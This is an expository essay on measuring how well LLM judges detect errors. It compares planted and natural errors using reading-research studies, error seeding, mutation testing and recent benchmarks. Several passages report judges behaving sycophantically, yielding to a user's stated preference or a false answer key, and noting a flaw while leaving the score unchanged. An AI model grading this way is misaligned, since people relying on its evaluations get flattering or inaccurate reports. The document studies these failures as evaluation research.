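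Afterwards, the students picked out about two-thirds of the inconsistent sentences. But those who had slowed down at an inconsistency were no more likely to pick it out than those who had not. A tester who relied only on reading speed would have classified some students differently from one who relied only on which sentences they picked out.

In a follow-up study with 36 students, only 29% correctly said that a passage without a planted error was consistent. Many of the objections came from students checking the passage against their own beliefs about history. LLM judges sometimes rely on their own knowledge in the same way when they reject a true statement about a source.

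### Twenty children and four stories

Winograd and Johnston (1980) set out to use this method in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm* but ended up criticising it. They suspected that poor readers miss errors because they do not bring the right background knowledge to a passage, and that a little preparation would help.

Twenty sixth graders each read four ten-sentence stories, two set at a circus and two in a church. Nine of the children had reading scores above the national median and 11 had scores below it. The stories were deliberately vague, and only the sixth sentence named the setting. The eighth sentence did not belong in the story. In one church story, for example, a batter hits a home run and everyone cheers.

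Before reading two of the stories, the child looked at a picture of children approaching the circus or the church and described what they might see inside. The experimenters said that other sixth graders had written the stories and asked the child to act as a consultant. After the child had read a story twice, the experimenters asked up to ten questions, from "Any comments?" to "Are there any sentences that don't fit?", and stopped once the child mentioned the error.

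Five of the nine good readers (56%) and two of the 11 poor readers (18%) mentioned all four errors. This standard is strict, because a child who misses one error fails it. Across all the stories, the children mentioned the error in 64 of 80 readings, including 33 before the experimenters had asked anything.

The picture made no difference on average, but the results for one story strongly contradicted the prediction. In that story, people in a church sit down when the music ends, and then a teacher tells the children to put their toys away. Some of the sixth graders apparently assumed the teacher was at Sunday school, so the sentence about toys made sense to them. Describing a church beforehand made this more likely. Winograd and Johnston scored each reading from 1, for an error mentioned during reading, to 12, for an error never mentioned. On this story, poor readers averaged 4.8 without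 the picture and 11.6 with it.

Each average comes from only five or six children, but they show how a reasonable inference can lead to a miss. The preparation seems to have given the children a way to fit the teacher into the scene, and the test counted that as a failure. With this story excluded, 88% of the good readers and 45% of the poor readers mentioned every error.

Winograd and Johnston listed 12 reasons why a reader might not mention an error. A reader might lack background knowledge, trust writers to be truthful, hesitate to criticise the experimenter, or expect a later sentence to clear things up. They then described five difficulties with the method:

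1. The tester cannot tell why a reader said nothing.
2. The reader may have a different standard of adequate understanding from the tester's.
3. Errors vary in kind, size and place, so results from one set may not apply to another.
4. Follow-up questions can change how the reader approaches the text.
5. People are not reliable witnesses to their own thinking.

Baker's work supports the second and third of these points. Some students did not respond to an error because they were reading for the main ideas and felt they had understood them. Baker also found that readers noticed errors close to a text's main point more often than the same errors lower in its structure. But in Baker and Anderson's later experiment, students found contradictions of main points and of details about equally often. One possible reason is that 41% of those who found a contradiction in a detail thought it involved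 a main idea.

### Readers who detect more errors tend to understand more

Later studies support the method to some extent. According to *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, children with comprehension difficulties do worse than other children on tasks with inconsistent texts, although researchers disagree about why.

Some newer tests also make the task clearer. *The Contributions of Language Skills and Comprehension Monitoring to Chinese Reading Comprehension* describes a test that uses practice items to explain what "not making sense" means. In one of its stories, a girl wears blue every day because it is her favourite colour, but then she likes everything to be purple. Three of the nine test stories are consistent, and children who report a problem have to explain it.

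Soto Fajardo, Gutierrez de Blume and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Tool to Detect and Repair Text Inconsistencies*, measured how closely detection and comprehension are related. They gave 146 Chilean university students 12 short texts with an inconsistency and two without. In one text, hot air rises in one sentence and goes down in a later one. The students had to find each inconsistency and suggest a repair. Detection scores correlated at 0.45 with scores on a standard reading test, and detection and repair together explained about 30% of the variation in those scores. Students in the top half on the reading test averaged 48% on detection, and the others averaged 21%.

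These results come from only four of the 12 texts, because Soto Fajardo and colleagues dropped eight that did not fit with the rest as measures of a single ability. The remaining four had shorter clauses, and their inconsistencies concerned the main idea, so the study provides little evidence about minor details, such as the year in the footbridge answer. The researchers also used the same students to select the texts and to test them, which may have made the relationship look stronger than it would in a new group.

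Even the better readers detected fewer than half of the errors. A low detection rate over many items is some evidence of poor comprehension, but a single miss is very weak evidence.

The relationship between comprehension and error detection may not hold for LLM judges. Testing this would require asking many judges comprehension questions about the same sources and comparing their scores with their detection rates, allowing for how readily each judge flags answers. Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and accurately grading other answers to it without a key.

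### Missing an error despite knowing better

Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this "Moses illusion". In the first experiments, by Erickson and Mattson, people gave the tempting answer 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. A common explanation is that people match only part of a question against what they remember, and a question about a biblical figure, an ark and animals matches the story of Noah closely enough.

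Another possibility is that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or other wrong term, and told them to choose "can't say" if a question could not be answered.

| Question | Tempting answer | "Can't say" |
|---|---|---|
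| Wrong term | 49% | 39% |
| Right term | 76% (the correct answer here) | 11% |

The students were explicitly allowed to object, but still gave the tempting answer to about half of the faulty questions. In later experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Students in the first experiment may have missed some of the errors because they didn't know the underlying facts, since students from the same population knew only about 70% of them.

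Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLM judges, which followed a false answer key more often when the wrong name was plausible. The cause may be different, but the finding means that missing a plausible swap is weak evidence that a judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

Experts miss planted errors in their own field too. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal invited 607 of its reviewers to assess three reports of medical trials into which researchers had inserted nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* says the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to about 3 errors, depending on the report. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

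These reviewers could probably understand a trial report. But a reviewer's job is to advise an editor, and one serious flaw may be enough to recommend rejection. A reviewer who listed few errors may therefore have stopped looking, or may not have understood the rest of the report.

### Which difficulties apply to LLM judges

Most of the difficulties that Winograd and Johnston described also affect tests of LLM judges, though testers can avoid some of them more easily.

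| Difficulty with human readers | With an LLM judge |
|---|---|
| Silence has many possible causes | Applies, though forgetting and shyness matter less. |
| The reader sets the standard | Applies. A judge asked whether an answer is "correct" has to decide how much a wrong year matters. |
| Errors vary in kind, size and place | Applies. |
| Follow-up questions affect later answers | Avoidable. The tester can ask each question in a new conversation. |
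| Reports of thinking are unreliable | Partly applies. A judge's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict, but the tester can score the verdict separately. |

Forgetting matters less for an LLM judge because its prompt usually contains the whole source. The judge can still fail to connect two passages, but distance alone did not prevent the judge that Wan and Chen tested on long stories from connecting them. Language models are not shy in the way children are, but they sometimes yield to a user's stated preference, which researchers call sycophancy, so a prompt that praises the answer could also keep a judge from reporting an error.

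Charitable repair is harder to rule out. Suppose the footbridge answer says that crews replaced three cables, while the source says that two had rusted. A judge could accept the answer by assuming that the crews also replaced a sound cable as a precaution. The children who put the teacher in Sunday school similarly added an assumption to make sense of the text.

This kind of repair is especially easy when an argument is missing a step. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about a moral question and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a planted contradiction, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. Six models also had more trouble with missing steps than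 with contradictions.

The same experiment shows how agreement with a conclusion can affect what readers report. People reported 55% of the contradictions when the argument reached the moral judgment marked as right in the collection the questions came from, and 82% when it reached the wrong one. But they also reported errors in sound arguments more often when the conclusion was wrong, 27% of the time compared with 4%. The gap between correct and false reports was therefore similar, at 51 points for right conclusions and 55 for wrong ones, which suggests that a wrong conclusion mainly made people more willing to object. LLM judges may behave similarly, since those that Taşaltı and colleagues tested usually accepted faulty working if the final answer was right.

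### How instructions change what judges report

If a judge misses errors but reports them when given clearer instructions, the misses were not due to an inability to understand the text. Three experiments have tested such instructions, in courtrooms, peer review and moral arguments.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write rulings on 120 US Supreme Court cases. Each model acted as the judge and read arguments from lawyers on both sides. The researchers had altered one side's arguments to misstate a procedural fact, usually what the lower court had decided, but left the official case record correct. One prompt gave the model only its role and task, while a second also listed its duties, including evaluating arguments by the evidence in the record.

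Under the basic prompt, 9% of the rulings pointed out and rejected the lawyer's error, compared with 25% when the prompt stated the duties. The increase varied widely between models.

| Model | Corrected the error, basic prompt | Corrected the error, duties stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3% | 24% |
| All eight models | 9% | 25% |

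Under the basic prompt, the models explicitly corrected only about one error in ten, but counting only these corrections would overstate how often the models were misled. Across both prompts, only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the false statement as fact. The others that did not correct it either gave the true fact without comment or did not mention the matter. Giving the true fact without comment avoids the error but does not report it, much as LLM judges sometimes acknowledge an answer's flaw in their explanation but leave the score unchanged.

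Xie and colleagues point out that the models may have remembered these cases from training instead of checking the record. A ruling that never mentions the fact gives no evidence that the model noticed the error. Every case contained a planted error, so the experiment cannot show whether the second prompt also produced false corrections. In the control condition of a separate peer-review task, stating the duties reduced models' agreement with a well-argued majority from 99% to 91%.

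For the second experiment, reported in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning manuscripts and left the evidence against each error in place. Two older open-weight models reviewed the manuscripts. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when given a one-sentence instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references.

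The low starting rate was therefore partly due to unclear instructions. A reviewer who receives an ordinary request may comment on a paper's originality and experiments without comparing every number in the abstract with the tables. But the models still did not report 78% of the errors when told to cross-check. The study has no false-alarm rate for the cross-checking instruction because the models reviewed unaltered manuscripts only under the ordinary request.

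Park and colleagues did measure false alarms, giving a judge the same moral arguments with three prompts. The first asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three kinds of planted error (omissions, contradictions and invented details). The third also told the judge to look for a missing premise. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

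| Prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 31% | 20% | 0.555 |
| Kinds of error defined | 79% | 20% | 0.795 |
| Told to look for omissions | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |

Defining the errors raised detection by 48 points without adding false alarms. The judge could evidently find most of the missing steps, but the general question had not made clear that a missing step counted as an error. The third prompt raised detection by another 11 points, but it made the judge object to half of the sound arguments. It also reduced detection of contradictions from 98% to 82%, perhaps because the judge was concentrating on omissions.

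Better detection under a new prompt shows that the judge was able to find the error, but not that it had noticed the error the first time and didn't report it. The new prompt may have led it to do work it had skipped before.

### Asking about the source after a miss

A tester can narrow down why a judge missed an error by separately testing the steps that Markman described. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* similarly distinguishes children who have not taken in one of two conflicting statements from children who have taken in both but not compared them.

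Suppose a judge has accepted the answer that the footbridge reopened in May 2021. The tester gives it the source again in three new conversations. In the first, the tester asks when the bridge closed and for how long. In the second, the tester asks when it reopened. In the third, the tester shows the judge the answer and asks whether its date matches the source.

| Two facts | Reopening date | Comparison with the answer | Most likely reason for the original miss |
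|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Misses the error | The judge did not find the facts in the source. |
| Right | Wrong | Misses the error | It did not combine them correctly. |
| Right | Right | Misses the error | It did not compare the date with the answer properly. |
| Right | Right | Finds the error | It did not check the date while grading, or it noticed the error and let it pass. |

Only the first two rows suggest that the judge failed to understand the source. To separate the two possibilities in the last row, the tester can repeat the original grading task and add a rule that any wrong date makes the answer incorrect. If the judge still accepts the answer, leniency is an unlikely explanation. If it now rejects the answer, the result is less clear, because the judge may have been lenient before or the rule may have prompted it to check the date.

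The tester should first run the original prompt several times, since the judge may have missed the error by chance. When Park and colleagues asked a judge about the same arguments five times, it identified omissions in only 28% of its replies, but it found 42% of the omissions at least once.

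## Whether planted errors stand in for real ones

A detection rate is the share of a tester's planted errors that a judge caught. People usually want to know how many of the errors in ordinary answers the judge will catch. Using the detection rate to estimate this assumes that the judge catches natural errors about as often as planted ones. A company that reads "90% of planted errors caught" as "10% of our errors will get through" is making this assumption, probably without noticing.

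### Error seeding and mutation testing

Software engineers have relied on the same assumption since the 1970s, when they began planting bugs in programs to estimate how many others remained. The method is called error seeding, and it resembles the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some of them. The tester plants a known number of errors, lets reviewers search, and counts what they find. If the search finds both kinds of error at the same rate, then

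total real errors = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a collection of answers, and a judge reports 16 of them along with 40 real errors. If the judge catches real errors at the same 80% rate as planted ones, the collection has an estimated 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real errors, of which 10 are unreported. But if it catches only 40% of real errors, the collection has 100, of which 60 are unreported.

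Mutation testing also plants bugs, but does so to evaluate a set of software tests. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. The score is the share of these "mutants" that make at least one test fail. This score is informative about real bugs only if programmers mostly make small slips, or if tests that catch small slips also catch larger mistakes. The rule-made errors in tests of LLM judges, such as a year shifted by one, are mutants of this kind.

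### Real and planted bugs in the same circuits

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, compared planted and real errors directly. Twelve models were shown short pieces of code describing digital circuits, one at a time with a specification, and had to say whether each was correct. Forty-two of the designs had two faulty versions. A language model had written one while trying to meet the specification, and a program had made the other by changing a single operation in the correct code. Simulations confirmed that both versions failed.

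The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They therefore found 476 real bugs and 495 planted ones, and the seeding estimate is

476 × 504 ÷ 495 ≈ 485 real bugs

This implies that the reviewers missed about 9 real bugs, but they missed 28. The detection rates look close, at 98% for planted bugs and 94% for real ones, but someone who has to deal with the missed bugs would face about three times as many as expected from the planted test.

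The 504 cases are the verdicts of twelve models on the same 42 designs, so they are far from independent. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounts for 9 of the 28 real misses and 4 of the 9 planted ones. Without it, the counts are 19 and 5 out of 462, a similar ratio, and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. The direction of the result is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. A tester would need nearly 400 independent bugs of each kind, or somewhat fewer if both kinds come from the same designs, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 94% detection rate from a 98% one.

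Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. The miss rate also varied with the kind of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed 6 of 120 (5%) in which the two outcomes of an if-else expression were swapped, which is close to their miss rate for real bugs. They missed none of the 132 with an altered logical operator. A test using only swapped outcomes would have predicted the miss rate for real bugs quite well, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

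A tester who plants an error knows what was changed, but someone has to establish that a natural error is really an error. The benchmark of real bugs originally had 120 pairs of correct and faulty code. In six of them, the "faulty" code did what the specification asked and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and Mahmud removed them before the main analysis.

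### A confidence score for database answers

Venkat and Anjali (October 2026) found a much larger gap in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, which examines a system that their own company develops. The system answers plain-language questions by writing database queries, then uses a confidence score to decide whether to show each answer, show it with a warning, or withhold it. The score combines fixed checks by a program, an LLM judge's assessment, and the agreement among five separate attempts at the question.

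To test the checks, they planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results. The answer therefore agreed with the faulty query, so the checks couldn't rely on a mismatch between the two, which is a common clue.

The program's own checks covered four kinds of planted error, such as a query that names a table that does not exist, and the system withheld every answer containing one. Detecting the other four kinds depended on the judge, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of those answers. The system withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

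The system also withheld many sound answers, so those figures should be read alongside its false alarms. For each kind of planted error, the sound answers in the table are the same 60 answers before the error was inserted.

| Kind of error | Faulty answers withheld | Sound answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong period, such as 2019 for 2018 | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48 points |
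| Planted: question reversed, such as lowest for highest | 75.0% | 33.3% | 42 points |
| Planted: wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37 points |
| Planted: part of the answer left out | 70.0% | 33.3% | 37 points |
| Natural, all kinds | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 points |

The system could tell answers with planted errors from sound ones reasonably well, but it could hardly tell the model's own wrong answers from its right ones. The difference for the model's own errors was about 6 points both in a rerun of the same questions and in a run on a second collection.

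The planted and natural figures are still not fully comparable. The planted figures cover four chosen kinds of error, while the natural figure covers whatever the model got wrong. The planted errors were also in answers to questions the model could handle, and natural errors tend to come from harder questions. A model may misread a hard question the same way in all five attempts, so that comparing them doesn't reveal the error, whereas an error planted in one finished answer is not shared by the other four.

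The labels are uncertain too, because another model decided which natural answers were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the answers with a more lenient version of that model, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Mislabelling can explain only a little of the gap. If all 114 were right, and the system withheld them as often as other right answers, it would still have withheld only about 47% of the remaining wrong ones.

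A different mix of errors can't explain the gap either. A judge's overall detection rate is an average of its rates for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall rate = sum of (share of errors of each kind × detection rate for that kind)

The system withheld at least 70% of the errors of each planted kind, so no mix of the eight kinds could bring the average down to 43.7%. The model must have made other kinds of errors, or harder versions of the same kinds.

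Venkat and Anjali describe an example in which someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names that state, and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's code. The table exists, the arithmetic is correct and the number in the answer matches the query's result. A tester who changes one part of a correct query is unlikely to produce this mistake.

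Planted errors can also make a check look useful when real errors of the kind it catches are rare. Venkat and Anjali designed a simpler score based on agreement, then added the program's checks and some of the judge's. On the second collection, these additions moved 157 right answers and 9 wrong ones from "show" to a lower category, and did not cause the system to withhold any more wrong answers. The program's checks had caught every planted error of the kinds they cover, but those kinds were rare among the model's real mistakes.

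### When training on planted errors helps with real ones

Results with planted errors sometimes carry over to real ones. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, studied false statements in peer reviews, such as a reviewer's claim that a paper left out a comparison it contains. They had a model insert many kinds of errors into real reviews and trained judges to recognise the altered reviews. To find natural errors, two experts checked 1,161 unaltered reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, against the papers. The experts did not see any judge's output, and they found false statements in 20 of the reviews.

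The next table compares results on altered and unaltered reviews from the same conference. The false-alarm rates for planted errors are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and recall for equal numbers of altered and original reviews.

| Judge | Planted errors detected | False alarms | Natural errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 85% | 13% | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
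| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 87% | 11% | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, no such training | 61% | 35% | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no such training | 92% | 80% | 20 of 20 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no such training | – | – | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

The trained Qwen3-32B caught every natural error, but the untrained version missed only one, catching 19, so this is weak evidence that the training helped. The fall in false alarms, from 337 reviews to 252, is better evidence. The smaller Qwen model also caught more natural errors and raised fewer false alarms after training. The training seems to have taught more than how to spot one model's planted errors, because the larger judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.02 when other models wrote them.

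With only 20 natural errors, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84%. The judge also gave one verdict for each review, so it could have flagged a review that contained an error because of some other sentence. Flagging reviews at random, at the judge's false-alarm rate of 22.1%, would have caught about four of the 20. Only 7% of the reviews it flagged contained a real error, compared with 85% of those flagged by Claude Opus 4.7.

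The untrained Qwen model did much better on natural errors than on planted ones, the reverse of the result for circuits and databases. One possible reason is that the 20 natural errors are only the ones that two people found. Both may have missed subtler false statements, and a judge that also missed them would not have lost marks. Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in a text, which is the problem error seeding was meant to solve.

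Lin and colleagues also describe 11 natural errors that they confirmed among 200 passages flagged by a trained judge. In one, the reviewer gave a threshold as 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.2. In another, the reviewer named the model Phi-3 when the paper used Phi-2. These closely resemble planted errors, but that is partly because the judge that selected them was trained on planted errors. Lin and colleagues warn that natural errors may involve more complex failures of reasoning, which are hard to imitate by editing a sentence.

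### Rankings and detection rates

A planted test could overstate how many errors judges catch and still rank the judges correctly. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, provide some evidence for this from tests of AI agents that trace a wrong figure in a company's data back to the fault that caused it. Tracing faults differs from grading answers, but the comparison between planted and real faults is similar.

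| Agent's model | Planted faults traced (128 attempts) | Real faults traced (39 or 40 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but there are only six possible orders, so a match would happen by chance one time in six. A smaller comparison of three older models also preserved the order, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

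The rates on planted and real faults were far apart, and not in a consistent direction. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on real faults than on planted ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse, so no single correction could turn the planted rates into the real ones. Differences in the kinds of fault probably explain some of this. In the smaller comparison, almost all the real faults were queries whose logic did not match what the analyst wanted, while many of the planted ones were structural, such as duplicated records.

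The circuit reviews show a similar pattern with more models. On the 42 shared designs, the models rank in almost the same order by overall accuracy with real bugs as with planted bugs (rank correlation about 0.95). But half the items in each test were the same correct pieces of code, and the models differed mainly in how often they wrongly rejected that code. Llama 3.3 70B missed the most bugs in both tests, and the other eleven models were within three misses of one another, too close to rank.

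### Inducing errors instead of writing them in

Some testers try to get both natural wording and a known error by arranging conditions that lead a model to make errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting language models' false statements, calls such tests semi-natural. Its other two classes, natural and synthetic, correspond to natural and planted errors.

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. Two scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in features such as what counts as an error, the unit of text the detector labels, and the mix of examples. By this standard, detection rates for planted and natural errors are separate measurements, even when the judge is the same.

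*Eval-Pair Matrix* uses the semi-natural approach. The researchers altered the source passages, had three models answer questions from them, and then showed judges the answers with the original passages. In one item, attendance at women's professional basketball games in the United States rose by 48% in the original source and 35% in the altered one. A model that accurately reads the altered source will report 35%, which is false according to the original. The model writes the whole answer around that number, so the answer has no edited sentence that could act as a construction artefact and reveal the error.

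But the tester no longer controls the result. Of 897 answers, only 437 gave just the false claim. Another 144 were refusals or statements that the evidence was insufficient, 53 gave both the true and the false claim, and 22 gave only the true one, presumably from the model's stored knowledge. Most of the rest did not address what the question asked. Another model had to sort the answers into these groups before anyone could calculate a detection rate.

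The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that adopted only the false claim and 66.7% of those that gave both claims. They also flagged some answers that had avoided the false claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none, because the answers contained other errors, the sorting model had mislabelled them, or the case was unclear. A model writing freely can make errors the tester did not plan, so the induced error may not be the only one in an answer.

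These errors are worded naturally, but the tester chose the false facts. The model that reported 35% did not misread its passage, which gave that figure, and a judge can find the error by comparing one number with another. The experiment also did not include the same false claims planted directly in finished answers, so we can't tell from its 84.6% whether induced errors are harder to catch.

A tester could make that comparison with the footbridge passage by getting the same wrong date, May 2021, in three ways. The tester could edit the reference answer, have a model answer from an altered passage in which the bridge was closed for twenty-six months instead of fourteen, or collect answers from models that read the original passage and miscounted the months. The judge would see the original passage when grading all three.

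If the judge caught the edited answers more often than the induced ones, the edits had probably left a trace it could detect. If it caught the induced answers more often than the miscounted ones, the false working in the miscounted answers might have misled it. Natural errors would take the most effort to collect. If models got the date wrong 5% of the time, the tester would need about 2,000 answers to find 100 of them.
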